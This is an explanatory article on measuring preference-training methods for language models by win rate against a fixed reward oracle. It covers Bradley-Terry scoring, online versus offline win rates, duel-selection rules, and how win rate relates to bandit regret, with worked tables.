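# Win rate against a reward oracle as a measure of alignment methods

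## What it means to score a model against a reward oracle

Researchers use the win rate against a reward oracle to compare methods for training language models on preferences. It is the share of prompts on which a fixed scoring model, the oracle, rates the trained model's answer above a reference answer, often one from the same model before training. The oracle replaces human judges, who would otherwise read both answers and choose between them.

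Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In preference training, the policy writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the winner more probable. The process then repeats with another prompt, and a run can include hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

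One human comparison costs between $1 and more than $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Even a smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, and Lambert notes that many new teams skip human data and use a ready-made reward model instead. Comparing methods costs even more because it requires several full runs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods on a pool of 200,000 prompts. At Lambert's prices, one human label per prompt would cost somewhere between $200,000 and $2 million.

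A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would like the answer. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reward oracle" for a strong reward model that an experimenter fixes and uses as the rater. "Oracle" means only that the learner can query the model but cannot look inside it, so the scores are not guaranteed to be right.

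Many training methods also train their own reward model on the labels they collect, and it is easy to confuse this model with the oracle. The learner's reward model changes as labels come in, while the oracle stays fixed. Experimenters usually make the oracle much larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used an oracle with 6 billion parameters and learner reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. Asghari and colleagues built their oracle on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far larger than the 9-billion-parameter policies they were training. They reasoned that human choices may also be more complex than the policy can represent.

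### From scores to preferences

A reward model returns scores, and preference training needs choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(y) for the score of answer y and r(y′) for the score of a rival answer to the same prompt. Then

P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

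Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater would pick the first answer 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 yield the same 0.73 as any other pair one point apart. A score of 12 therefore means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a 12 from another reward model. Gao and colleagues addressed this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

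The formula also makes a less obvious assumption, which real people's preferences need not satisfy. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Bradley-Terry then requires them to prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778, because the odds multiply. The odds are 1.5 and about 2.33, their product is 3.5, and odds of 3.5 to 1 are a probability of about 0.778.

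### Two ways to count a win

Let π be the policy, μ the source of the reference answers and D the collection of prompts. The win rate of π over μ is

WR(π, μ) = E[ P(y beats y′) ], with x drawn from D, y from π given x, and y′ from μ given x.

The win rate is the probability that the rater prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer to the same prompt, averaged over many draws of prompts and answers. Zhang and Ranganath prove that this is the only kind of measure, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability, that both follows the raters' preferences and weights each answer by how often the policy gives it. The win rate depends on the choice of prompts, reference and rater.

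When a reward oracle is the rater, the averaged win rate uses the Bradley-Terry value as the probability, while the hard win rate uses 1 if the oracle scores the policy's answer higher and 0 otherwise. Here are both for three invented prompts.

| Prompt | Policy's score | Reference score | Difference | Hard count | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.55 |
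| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Win rate | | | | 67% | 39% |

On the same six scores, the policy clearly wins under the hard version and clearly loses under the other. It is slightly better on two prompts and much worse on the third, and the hard version doesn't take the size of the margins into account. I chose the scores to show this difference. On a thousand real prompts, the two versions will more often put the same side ahead, but by different amounts.

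The averaged version also has a weakness, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the table by ten leaves the hard win rate at 67% but raises the averaged one from 39% to 61%. The averaged version is therefore only as meaningful as the oracle's scale, on which a lead of 1 has to correspond to raters choosing that answer about 73% of the time. The hard version needs no such calibration, but it does need a rule for ties. If the policy and the reference give identical answers, the comparison counts as 0.5 in the averaged version and as a loss in a strict hard count.

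An average win rate of 60% is also ambiguous. It can mean a slight edge on every prompt, or near-certain wins on 60% of the prompts and near-certain losses on the rest.

### Oracles that repeat themselves and oracles that draw lots

The same choice comes up when the oracle is used to label training data. A deterministic oracle always marks the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 comparisons this way, after trying randomly drawn labels and finding the results noisier. These labels don't record the margin, so the lead of 0.2 for prompt 1 in the table would produce the same label as a lead of 3.

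A random oracle computes the Bradley-Terry probability that one answer beats the other, then draws the winner with that probability. Asghari and colleagues generated their training labels this way. On prompt 1, such an oracle would pick the policy's answer 55% of the time. Any one label may therefore favor the answer with the lower reward, but the frequencies over many labels show how close the two rewards are.

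Some experimenters add noise more crudely. In one version of their experiments, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*) labelled comparisons with a deterministic oracle and then flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. The higher-scoring answer then wins three times in four, however large its lead. Bradley-Terry noise mostly affects pairs with similar scores, and this seems closer to how people disagree.

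A deterministic oracle gives the hard win rate, and a random oracle gives the averaged win rate in the long run. For evaluation, there is little reason to draw labels at random. With only the three prompts above, a random oracle would record no wins about 18% of the time. Averaging the probabilities removes this source of error and has no drawback. Asghari and colleagues accordingly drew labels at random for training and averaged the probabilities over 1,000 separate prompts for evaluation. The method used for training does not determine the one used for evaluation, so readers have to check both.

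### Learning from duels

The theory behind these experiments comes from bandit problems and predates chatbots. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about them only by playing. In a dueling bandit problem, the gambler picks two machines and learns only which one did better. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context, which is information that arrives before each choice and affects which option is best. In its web search example, a user enters a query, the engine blends two candidate rankings of the results, and the user's response shows which ranking served better.

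Preference training has the same setup, with a prompt in place of the query and answers in place of the rankings. For each prompt, the learner produces two answers, receives a label for which one wins, and may adjust before the next prompt. It does not receive the scores or any information about how a third answer would have done. The label budget is the number of duels the experimenter allows.

Theorists grade such a learner by its regret, which measures how far its answers fell short of the best ones it could have offered. A learner adds no regret in a round where it offers two of the best possible answers, but it adds some when it tries a doubtful answer to learn something, even if what it learns improves its later answers.

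Regret requires a best answer, which may not exist with human raters. Dudík and colleagues point out that a population's preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even when each person's preferences are consistent. They solve this by letting the learner randomise, since some random mixture of policies always at least ties with every rival. A reward oracle that gives each answer one score avoids the problem, because scores cannot run in a circle. This is convenient for the experimenter, but it also makes the oracle simpler in this respect than the human raters it replaces.

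### Where simulated raters came from

Gao and colleagues used a simulated rater in 2022 because they needed many measurements of small effects, and human labels would have cost too much. In 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues built a general test bed, *AlpacaFarm*, on the same idea. Instead of reward models, they used thirteen simulated annotators, made by giving commercial language models such as GPT-4 different prompts. They flipped 25% of the labels for training to imitate human inconsistency, but flipped none for evaluation, since uniform noise does not change the ranking of models. It turns a win rate of 80% into 65% and one of 60% into 55%, which halves the gap between them.

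Replacing human labellers cut the cost of a thousand training labels about fiftyfold, to $6. Judging a single model on 805 instructions cost $242 with crowdworkers, so a study that follows four methods through twenty checkpoints each would need eighty such evaluations, at a cost of more than $19,000. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives lack of money as the reason for replacing human labellers and commercial models with an 8-billion-parameter preference model.

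A fixed judge is also repeatable. It applies the same standard to every method and checkpoint, and another laboratory with the same model can rerun the evaluation, whereas human raters tire, disagree and leave. But Lambert describes a trade-off in which human labels are noisy with little bias, and synthetic labels are the reverse. Adding prompts averages out noise but not bias, so a larger evaluation with the same oracle estimates that oracle's preference more precisely without getting closer to anyone else's.

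Dubois and colleagues checked their simulation against people. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth human did (66%). The team also trained and judged methods in simulation, and separately trained and judged them with human feedback. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models the team had not trained itself. This is good evidence for using simulation to choose between methods, at least for 7-billion-parameter models answering simple single-turn instructions.

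The win rates themselves carried over poorly from simulated annotators to people. All of them were measured against the same OpenAI model, Davinci003. ChatGPT won 61.4% of its comparisons according to the simulated annotators and 52.9% according to people. Training a policy on simulated labels with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised its simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. That gain did not appear with human raters, who gave the starting model 44% and the trained one 43%.

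A win rate against a reward oracle measures how often the oracle scores a model's answers higher than the answers they are compared with. Showing whether people would prefer the same answers requires separate evidence.

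## Choosing between online and offline win rate

Online win rate scores the answers a learner submits to duels during training, while offline win rate scores the final policy's answers to other prompts. The right choice depends on who had to read the training answers.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two kinds of test. In a medical trial for a severe disease, the subjects are ill and need a cure, so every wrong treatment matters. A cosmetics firm comparing formulas for a cream has a separate test phase, in which it measures something like skin moisture. Testing a bad formula takes one measurement, the same as testing a good one, so only the cream the firm finally sells matters.

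Liu and colleagues apply the same division to language models. Learning from live users is like the medical trial. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and both go to someone who wanted help. Bandit theorists call this the explore-and-exploit setting, because the learner has to try things out while serving people well. Learning from paid annotators is like the cosmetics firm's case. The annotators can read poor answers without harm, provided their labels lead to a good policy. This is called best-arm identification, where an "arm" is one of the gambler's slot machines.

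Some companies train models on live users. A reinforcement-learning course from Daily Dose of DS reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described such a system in March 2026. The system serves training checkpoints to users and turns their interactions into rewards. An improved checkpoint can ship as often as every five hours, and until then users are exposed to any faults in the current one.

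### What each number counts

The online win rate scores the answers that the learner puts into duels while it collects labels. For T training prompts, it is

Online win rate = (1/T) × Σ ½ [ P(y beats z) + P(y′ beats z) ],

where the sum runs over the prompts, y and y′ are the learner's two answers to a prompt, and z is the reference answer to it. The training labels cannot supply this number. They record whether y beat y′, and one of the two wins every duel even if both are terrible. The experimenter therefore has to ask the oracle for additional comparisons with z, which the learner never sees.

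The offline win rate scores the current policy on a fixed set of n holdout prompts:

Offline win rate at time t = (1/n) × Σ P(y beats z),

where the policy as it stands at time t writes y. Repeating the test at intervals produces a curve. Bubeck and colleagues give a reason for wanting the whole curve: the experimenter may not know in advance when the money or time will run out, and then needs a learner with good anytime performance, one that has a good policy to hand over at any moment.

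Online win rate is an average over all of training, so weak early answers continue to lower it even after the policy improves. If a policy becomes excellent only in the last tenth of a run, the average will barely rise. Offline win rate does not include answers from earlier in training.

The two win rates can also measure different systems. In Liu and colleagues' method, the learner writes many candidate answers during training and uses its own reward model to choose which two to compare. In the offline test, the policy usually answers without this selection step. The online win rate can therefore be higher than the offline one even if the policy hasn't got worse.

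Counting both answers in a duel is a convention. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regret definitions that count both answers from those that count only the main policy's answer, which let a second policy explore without adding to regret. If a product shows users both answers, both should count. If users see only the main answer and the other goes to an annotator, averaging the two would understate the quality of what users received.

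The words "online" and "offline" also describe training methods, which causes confusion. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, while online training collects new ones from the policy as it changes. A policy can be trained online and evaluated offline, as in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026).

### How the learner chooses its duels

In a study presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a task in which the model summarises Reddit posts. They used 50,000 training prompts and a budget of 50,000 labels. The oracle was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

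The SEA learner uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. A Thompson sampler keeps a collection of reward functions plausible given the data so far. Each round, it draws one at random and acts as if that one were true. Early on, the functions differ a lot, so the draws lead to varied choices. As data accumulates, the functions converge and the learner settles on good options.

SEA uses 20 small neural networks, called heads, on top of a frozen language model with 0.4 billion parameters. Each head starts from different random weights, and a penalty keeps it near its starting point so that the heads do not become copies of one another. Their outputs tend to be similar for answers like those already labelled and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

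1. The current policy writes 20 candidate answers.
2. The learner picks a head at random and takes the candidate which that head scores highest. This is the first answer.
3. It chooses a second answer by one of two rules, depending on the setting.
4. The oracle marks the winner. After the first 1,000 samples, a randomly chosen head replaces the oracle in about 30% of cases, which uses no label.
5. The heads train on the oracle's labels only. The policy trains on both kinds, using DPO (direct preference optimisation) or a similar algorithm.

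Under the live-use rule, the learner chooses the second answer by repeating step 2 with new random heads until it gets a different candidate, so each answer is rated best by at least one head. Under the annotator rule, every head predicts the probability that the first answer would beat each remaining candidate, and the learner chooses the candidate for which these predictions vary most.

A hypothetical example with three heads and four candidates shows the difference. Suppose the learner draws head 1 and so takes A as its first answer.

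| Candidate | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Predicted chance that A beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | |
| B | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 57%, 43%, 60% |
| C | 1.8 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 55%, 94%, 82% |
| D | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 98%, 98%, 98% |

The live-use rule redraws until it gets head 2, then picks B, which all three heads score as good. The annotator rule picks C, because the heads' scores differ most on how it compares with A. C may well be a poor answer, and under this rule a live user would have to read it. Neither rule picks D, because all the heads score it as bad and a label would add almost no information.

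### The experiment that separates the two metrics

Liu and colleagues compared both rules with a third strategy, pure uncertainty seeking, which sends the oracle the pair the heads disagree about most, regardless of quality. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model with each strategy and measured both online and offline win rates.

| Strategy | Online win rate | Offline win rate |
|---|---|---|
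| Thompson sampling, live-use rule | best | slowest to improve |
| Thompson sampling, annotator rule | middle | fastest to improve |
| Pure uncertainty seeking | worst | middle |

The online order is expected, since the live-use rule puts two promising answers into each duel, while uncertainty seeking does not select answers for quality. The offline order is more surprising, because the strategy with the best training answers was the slowest to produce a good policy.

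Liu and colleagues explain this in two ways. First, duels chosen for uncertainty give the learner more information per label. Second, the live-use rule keeps pairing answers of similarly high quality, which makes the training updates small. DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and if the two answers are very similar, most of the change probably cancels out.

The results come from one small model, one task and one oracle. They are enough to show that the metrics can rank the same strategies differently, so a study that reports only one metric cannot assume the other would give the same ranking. They are much weaker evidence that the annotator rule will be the best choice elsewhere.

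Bandit theory helps explain the live-use rule's slow offline progress. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, shows that ordinary Thompson sampling eventually devotes almost all its measurements to the option that already looks best, so it needs a huge number of them to confirm that no alternative is better. Russo proposes dividing the measurements between the two leading candidates. The live-use rule already requires a second, different answer, however, so Russo's argument explains only part of its slow progress. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that very low regret during learning limits how good the final choice can be.

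A larger comparison supports the explanation about similar answers better than the one about uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used several strategies to pick pairs of answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The last column below shows the trained model's average gain across four benchmarks, in percentage points.

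| Strategy for picking pairs | Mean score of the answers picked | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling (similar to the live-use rule) | 4.72 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB (also aims for low regret) | 4.77 | 1.6 |
| Random pairs | 4.04 | 4.6 |
| Pure uncertainty seeking | 3.41 | 1.6 |
| A likely best answer with a likely worst one | 3.36 | 12.7 |

The two low-regret strategies picked the best answers but trained weaker models than random pairs did. These scores are only analogous to an online win rate, because the answers came from other models, not the policy being trained. Still, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, better training answers did not produce a better final policy. The result also depends on the training algorithm. Double Thompson sampling did much better with two alternatives to DPO, but only on large datasets.

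Pure uncertainty seeking did badly here, although it had beaten the live-use rule offline in the earlier study. The difference is probably due in part to the pool of candidates. Melikidze and colleagues found that the strategy kept choosing small, older models, whose erratic answers were hard to predict. When all the candidates come from the policy itself, there are no such models to choose. Asghari and colleagues had the policy write 16 candidates and sent the most uncertain pair for labelling, which gave a better policy than labelling a random pair. They also trained the policy on additional pairs of the candidates their reward model scored highest and lowest. The uncertain pairs improved the reward model, while the additional pairs gave the policy clear contrasts to learn from.

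### Matching the metric to the method

Asghari and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues scored only the resulting policy, which is consistent with a strategy that doesn't try to give good answers during training. For the prompts they sent to the oracle, Singhal and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' annotator rule, but they first discarded near-even pairs, for which their reward heads predicted a win probability between roughly 29% and 71%. An online win rate would count the exploratory answers against both methods, although no user has to read them.

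The opposite mismatch also occurs. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) for choosing duels by double Thompson sampling, which suits live use, but measuring the resulting system's performance as if annotators had supplied the labels. A method can look weak in such a test because it was designed for a different use.

There is little practical reason to omit either win rate from a simulated study. The group's software library, *OAT* (Liu, Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024), runs the oracle as a service during training, both to label duels and to evaluate the model at any point. Logging the online win rate requires some extra oracle calls and a reference answer for each training prompt.

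Even with the right metric, the ranking of methods still depends on the rater. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model from OpenAI, in place of the Skywork oracle. They compared SEA with two rival exploration methods, APL and XPO, and with a passive baseline that compares two ordinary samples from the policy. With Skywork and the 1-billion-parameter model, APL learned clearly faster than the baseline, while XPO finished only slightly ahead of it and fell behind at larger sizes. With GPT-4o-mini, APL started fast but was overtaken by the baseline, while XPO had an unstable start but finished clearly ahead of the baseline. SEA came first with both raters.

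Liu and colleagues ran this test because Skywork always gives the same verdict on a pair, while human choices are partly random. They suggest that randomness in GPT-4o-mini's feedback made the learning curves more erratic. But GPT-4o-mini also has different preferences from Skywork, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the randomness or the different preferences reversed the order of APL and XPO. SEA's lead is more believable than that order because SEA led with feedback from either model.

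### A worked choice

In this invented example, two learners, A and B, each train on 40,000 prompts in four equal stages. A uses a rule similar to the live-use rule, and B uses one similar to the annotator rule.

| Stage | A online | B online | A offline | B offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 48% | 57% | 60% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 68% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 71% | 80% |
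| Average | 63% | 55% | | |

B's online win rate of 63% in stage 4 is compatible with a policy that wins 80% offline. If the policy's first answers win 78% of the time and its exploratory second answers win 48% of the time, its online average is 63%.

If paid annotators read the training answers, B is the better choice. It leads offline at every stage, so its policy is better whether training finishes or the money runs out halfway. A's eight-point online lead has no value here because it only means that the annotators read better summaries.

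A is the better choice if live users read the training answers and the system will keep learning from them. Each learner shows 80,000 answers during the four stages. A's answers beat the reference 50,400 times and B's answers beat it 44,000 times, so B's exploration gives users 6,400 fewer winning answers.

A company that trains on live users for a while, then freezes the policy and keeps serving it, needs both win rates. After training, B wins nine more comparisons per hundred than A, assuming the offline test resembles real use, so B makes up its 6,400 lost wins after about 71,000 further answers. A product that will serve fewer answers than that should use A, and one that will serve millions should use B, unless the poorer answers during training would drive its users away first.

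## What a win rate says about regret

Bandit theorists evaluate a learner by its regret, while preference-training experiments report win rates. Liu and colleagues connect the two, writing that win rate "can reflect both the agent's cumulative regret and anytime regret". Cumulative regret is the learner's total shortfall over all rounds. They use "anytime regret" to mean the current policy's shortfall at any point in the run.

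On the same prompts, a higher win rate means lower regret if we measure regret in lost wins, but the win rate doesn't tell us how large that regret is. If we measure regret in reward instead, the method with the higher win rate can have the higher regret.

### Two formulas for the regret of a duel

Let y* be the best possible answer to a prompt, and y and y′ the two answers that the learner submits. The dueling regret of the round is

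P(y* beats y) + P(y* beats y′) − 1.

If both answers are as good as y*, each probability is 0.5 and the regret is 0. If y* is certain to beat both, the regret is 1.

Liu and colleagues add that, under Bradley-Terry, the same regret can be rewritten in terms of rewards:

r(y*) − (r(y) + r(y′)) / 2.

The two formulas are related but not equal. The table shows both for a duel between two answers that fall short of the best by the same amount.

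| Reward regret | Chance that y* beats each answer | Dueling regret | Dueling regret ÷ reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.17 |

For small gaps, dueling regret is about half of reward regret. For large gaps, the sigmoid flattens because y* already wins almost every time. For example, doubling the reward gap from 3 to 6 adds only 0.09 to the dueling regret.

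*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that, in the notation used here, dueling regret is always at most half of reward regret and at least 2κ times it, where κ is the lowest slope of the sigmoid over the possible gaps. If gaps can reach 6, 2κ is about 0.005. This lower limit is very loose, since the true ratio of dueling regret to reward regret for such gaps never falls below the 0.17 in the table.

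The formulas can also rank two duels in opposite orders. If both answers fall short by 1, the reward regret is 1 and the dueling regret is 0.462. If one answer is perfect and the other falls short by 3, the reward regret rises to 1.5 but the dueling regret drops to 0.453.

With a deterministic oracle, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the dueling formula is almost useless for comparing learners. The best answer beats every worse one with probability 1, so the regret is 1 in every round where neither answer is as good as the best one. Learners rarely find the single best summary of a Reddit post, so good and bad learners would both have a regret of about 1 per round.

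Both formulas count the two answers equally. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) lists the reward version as one of two standard definitions. The other is weak regret, which compares the best answer only with the better of the two in the duel. It suits a product whose users see both answers and keep the one they like. Under weak regret, a learner can use the best option as one of the two answers and explore with the other without adding regret. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) gives an algorithm whose expected weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs, whereas its bound for the averaging definition grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

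The online win rate averages over both answers, so it has no direct connection to weak regret. An experimenter who cares about weak regret should score only the better answer in each duel. Averaging is more cautious, though. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) shows that if users tend to choose the better option, the expected regret of their choice is no higher than the pair's average regret.

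### From win rate to shortfall

Let z be the reference answer to each prompt, and let W* be the online win rate of an imaginary learner that always gives the best answer:

W* = (1/T) × Σ P(y* beats z).

In each round, a real learner falls short of this by P(y* beats z) − ½ [P(y beats z) + P(y′ beats z)]. Adding up the T rounds gives

total shortfall = T × (W* − online win rate).

W* depends only on the prompts, the reference answers and the oracle, so it is the same for every method in a well-run comparison. The method with the highest online win rate therefore has the smallest total shortfall, even though nobody can search every possible answer to find W*.

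The ratio between two shortfalls depends on W*. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, learner A had an online win rate of 63% over 40,000 prompts and learner B had 55%. If W* is 75%, their shortfalls are 4,800 and 8,000, so A's is 40% smaller. If W* is 95%, they are 12,800 and 16,000, so A's is only 20% smaller. The difference is 3,200 in both cases. A paper that reports only win rates can therefore support the claim that A had less regret than B, but not the claim that A had 40% less.

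Two papers that use different prompts or references have different values of W*, so the difference between their win rates is not the difference in regret. An experimenter can find a lower bound on W* by drawing a hundred answers to each prompt from strong models, keeping the one the oracle scores highest, and computing the win rate of the kept answers.

This shortfall differs from the dueling regret because it compares answers through z instead of directly with y*. If the reference answers are the best possible ones, the shortfall is exactly half the dueling regret. When the reference is weak, win rates barely distinguish between strong policies. Suppose one policy's answers score 4 points above the reference and another's score 6 points above. Their averaged win rates are 98.2% and 99.8%, although the second policy would beat the first 88% of the time in a duel. With hard counts, both policies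 have a win rate of 100% and a shortfall of zero, however much better the best possible answers are.

### A higher win rate with more reward regret

The sigmoid's flattening can also reverse a ranking. Suppose policies C and D each answer two prompts, and the oracle scores their answers relative to the reference.

| Policy | Reward gaps over the reference | Averaged win rate | Hard win rate | Mean gap |
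|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 73.1% | 100% | 1.0 |
| D | −0.1, 3 | 71.4% | 50% | 1.45 |

C has the higher win rate by either count, but D has the higher mean reward and so the lower reward regret. If the best possible answers score 4 points above the reference, C falls short of them by 3.0 points on average and D by 2.55. D's lead of 3 points on the second prompt is three times C's, but it raises the chance of winning only from 73% to 95%. D also narrowly loses the first prompt, so it gets no credit for that prompt under the hard count.

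Whether D is really better depends on how far we trust the oracle's scale. Reward models usually learn their scale from comparisons, which contain little information about large gaps. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) explains that as the gap grows, the slope of the sigmoid shrinks exponentially and the outcome becomes nearly certain. At a gap of 6, Bradley-Terry predicts that the weaker answer wins about 2.5 times in 1,000, and at a gap of 7 about 0.9 times. Telling these apart would take thousands of comparisons. At D's gap of 3, the weaker answer still wins 47 times in 1,000, which is easier to measure. A method whose high mean reward comes from a few very large leads deserves more suspicion, because those scores may mostly be the reward model's extrapolation.

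### Is win rate the only sound measure?

The proof by Zhang and Ranganath mentioned earlier, that only win rate has a basis in preference data alone, starts from two conditions.

The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, which has one prompt, one answer from the policy and one reference answer. In that case, the measure must rise whenever the probability that raters prefer the policy's answer rises.

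The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the measure to weight cases by how often they occur. If a policy gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the score for always giving A plus 0.3 times the score for always giving B. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of reference answers.

Breaking any mixture down into single cases and adding them up leaves only measures of the form

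E[ h(P(y beats z)) ],

where h is any strictly increasing function. Choosing h(p) = p gives the ordinary averaged win rate. Other choices stretch some parts of the probability scale and compress others, so the theorem justifies a whole family of measures. The hard win rate is not in the family when preferences are probabilistic, because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

If Bradley-Terry holds, average reward is in the family, because setting h to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid and returns r(y) − r(z). The measure is then the policy's mean reward minus the reference's mean reward. C and D are therefore a case where two members of the family give conflicting results, and the theorem doesn't determine which is right.

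An advantage of average reward over win rate is that changing the reference doesn't change the order of the policies, because it shifts every policy's result by the same amount. Changing the reference can change their order by win rate. For example, if the reference answers in the table scored 3 points higher, C's gaps would be −2 and −2, and D's would be −3.1 and 0. C's averaged win rate would be 12% and D's 27%, so D would lead instead. Average reward also gives reward regret by the same subtraction as before, with the best possible mean reward in place of W*.

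When people are the raters, the Bradley-Terry assumption may fail, and this justification for average reward then no longer applies. In a simulation with a random Bradley-Terry oracle, the assumption holds by construction. The oracle already computes the scores, so a paper can report the mean score next to the win rate without any extra scoring. If the two measures rank the methods differently, the reader learns that the result depends on a few large gaps in score.

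Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under Bradley-Terry, the policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer maximises every measure in the family against every reference. This is reassuring for training but helps little in comparing real policies, which all fall short of this optimum.

The second condition is easier to reject because it requires simple averaging, and someone deploying a medical chatbot may care much more about its worst answer in a thousand than its average one. The result also applies only to evaluations that use "preference data alone." Raters' choices may not reveal whether a program runs or a citation exists, and an evaluator who can check these things has good reason to. Zhang and Ranganath accept that other measures are possible with outside assumptions, and their result doesn't show that evaluators should rely only on preferences.

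### The regret of the policy handed over

Bubeck and colleagues define simple regret as the expected reward of the best option minus the expected reward of the option that the learner recommends when it stops. For a language model, the recommendation is the current policy, and the earlier subtraction works again:

shortfall at time t = W* on the holdout prompts − offline win rate at time t.

This is simple regret measured in wins, and Liu and colleagues call it "anytime regret". Their offline test uses greedy decoding, so it measures the shortfall of the policy's greedy answers, not of the random samples it produces in training.

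Low cumulative regret guarantees that the run contains a good policy. Suppose a learner tries option 1 in 70 rounds, option 2 in 20 and option 3 in 10, and the options fall short of the best by 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Its cumulative regret is 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. If we pick one of the 100 rounds at random and recommend the option the learner tried in it, the expected shortfall is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05, which is the cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds. The two are equal for any run, because the expected shortfall of a randomly chosen round is the average shortfall across the run.

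If a learner averages a 5-point shortfall during training, a random snapshot of it has an expected shortfall of 5 points on similar prompts. This gives a ceiling on the expected shortfall, although in practice people would use the latest snapshot, which is usually better. In a language-model experiment, the guarantee covers the policy together with any step that selected its training answers from a pool of candidates, so the policy alone could do worse.

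### Why low regret can lead to a worse final choice

The guarantee has a counterpart in the other direction. Bubeck and colleagues consider three or more options that each pay either 1 or 0, with different chances of paying and none certain to pay. Suppose a learner guarantees that its cumulative regret after n rounds grows no faster than some rate ε(n) on every problem of this kind. Then, for at least one ordering of the options,

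expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the second best, and D is a constant that depends on the options. The lower the guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher this floor. The theorem mentions ordering because a learner that always picks the first option would be right by luck whenever that option is the best.

The proof relies on the chance that a good option does badly at first. An option that pays 60% of the time has about a 1% chance of paying nothing in its first five tries, and about a one in 91 million chance of paying nothing in its first twenty. To avoid discarding a good option, a learner has to keep trying options that have paid nothing so far, and each try adds regret if the option really is worthless. A learner that guarantees low regret has to give up on such options early, so it will occasionally discard the best one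 and never discover the mistake.

The learners that best limit cumulative regret have cumulative regret that grows with the logarithm of n, but their simple regret can then fall no faster than a power of n. Trying every option equally often makes cumulative regret grow in proportion to n, but simple regret falls exponentially, so equal testing makes the better final choice in the long run.

However, equal testing can take a very large number of rounds to overtake a low-regret method. Bubeck and colleagues simulated problems with 20 options and compared equal testing with UCB, a standard low-regret method that plays the option with the highest plausible payoff. At moderate numbers of rounds, UCB also had lower simple regret. With 1,000 rounds, equal testing tries each option only 50 times, including the obviously poor ones, while UCB soon concentrates on the leading few. By the time equal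 testing overtakes UCB, simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes below the computer's precision. Bubeck and colleagues advise reading the theorem as a statement about very large numbers of rounds.

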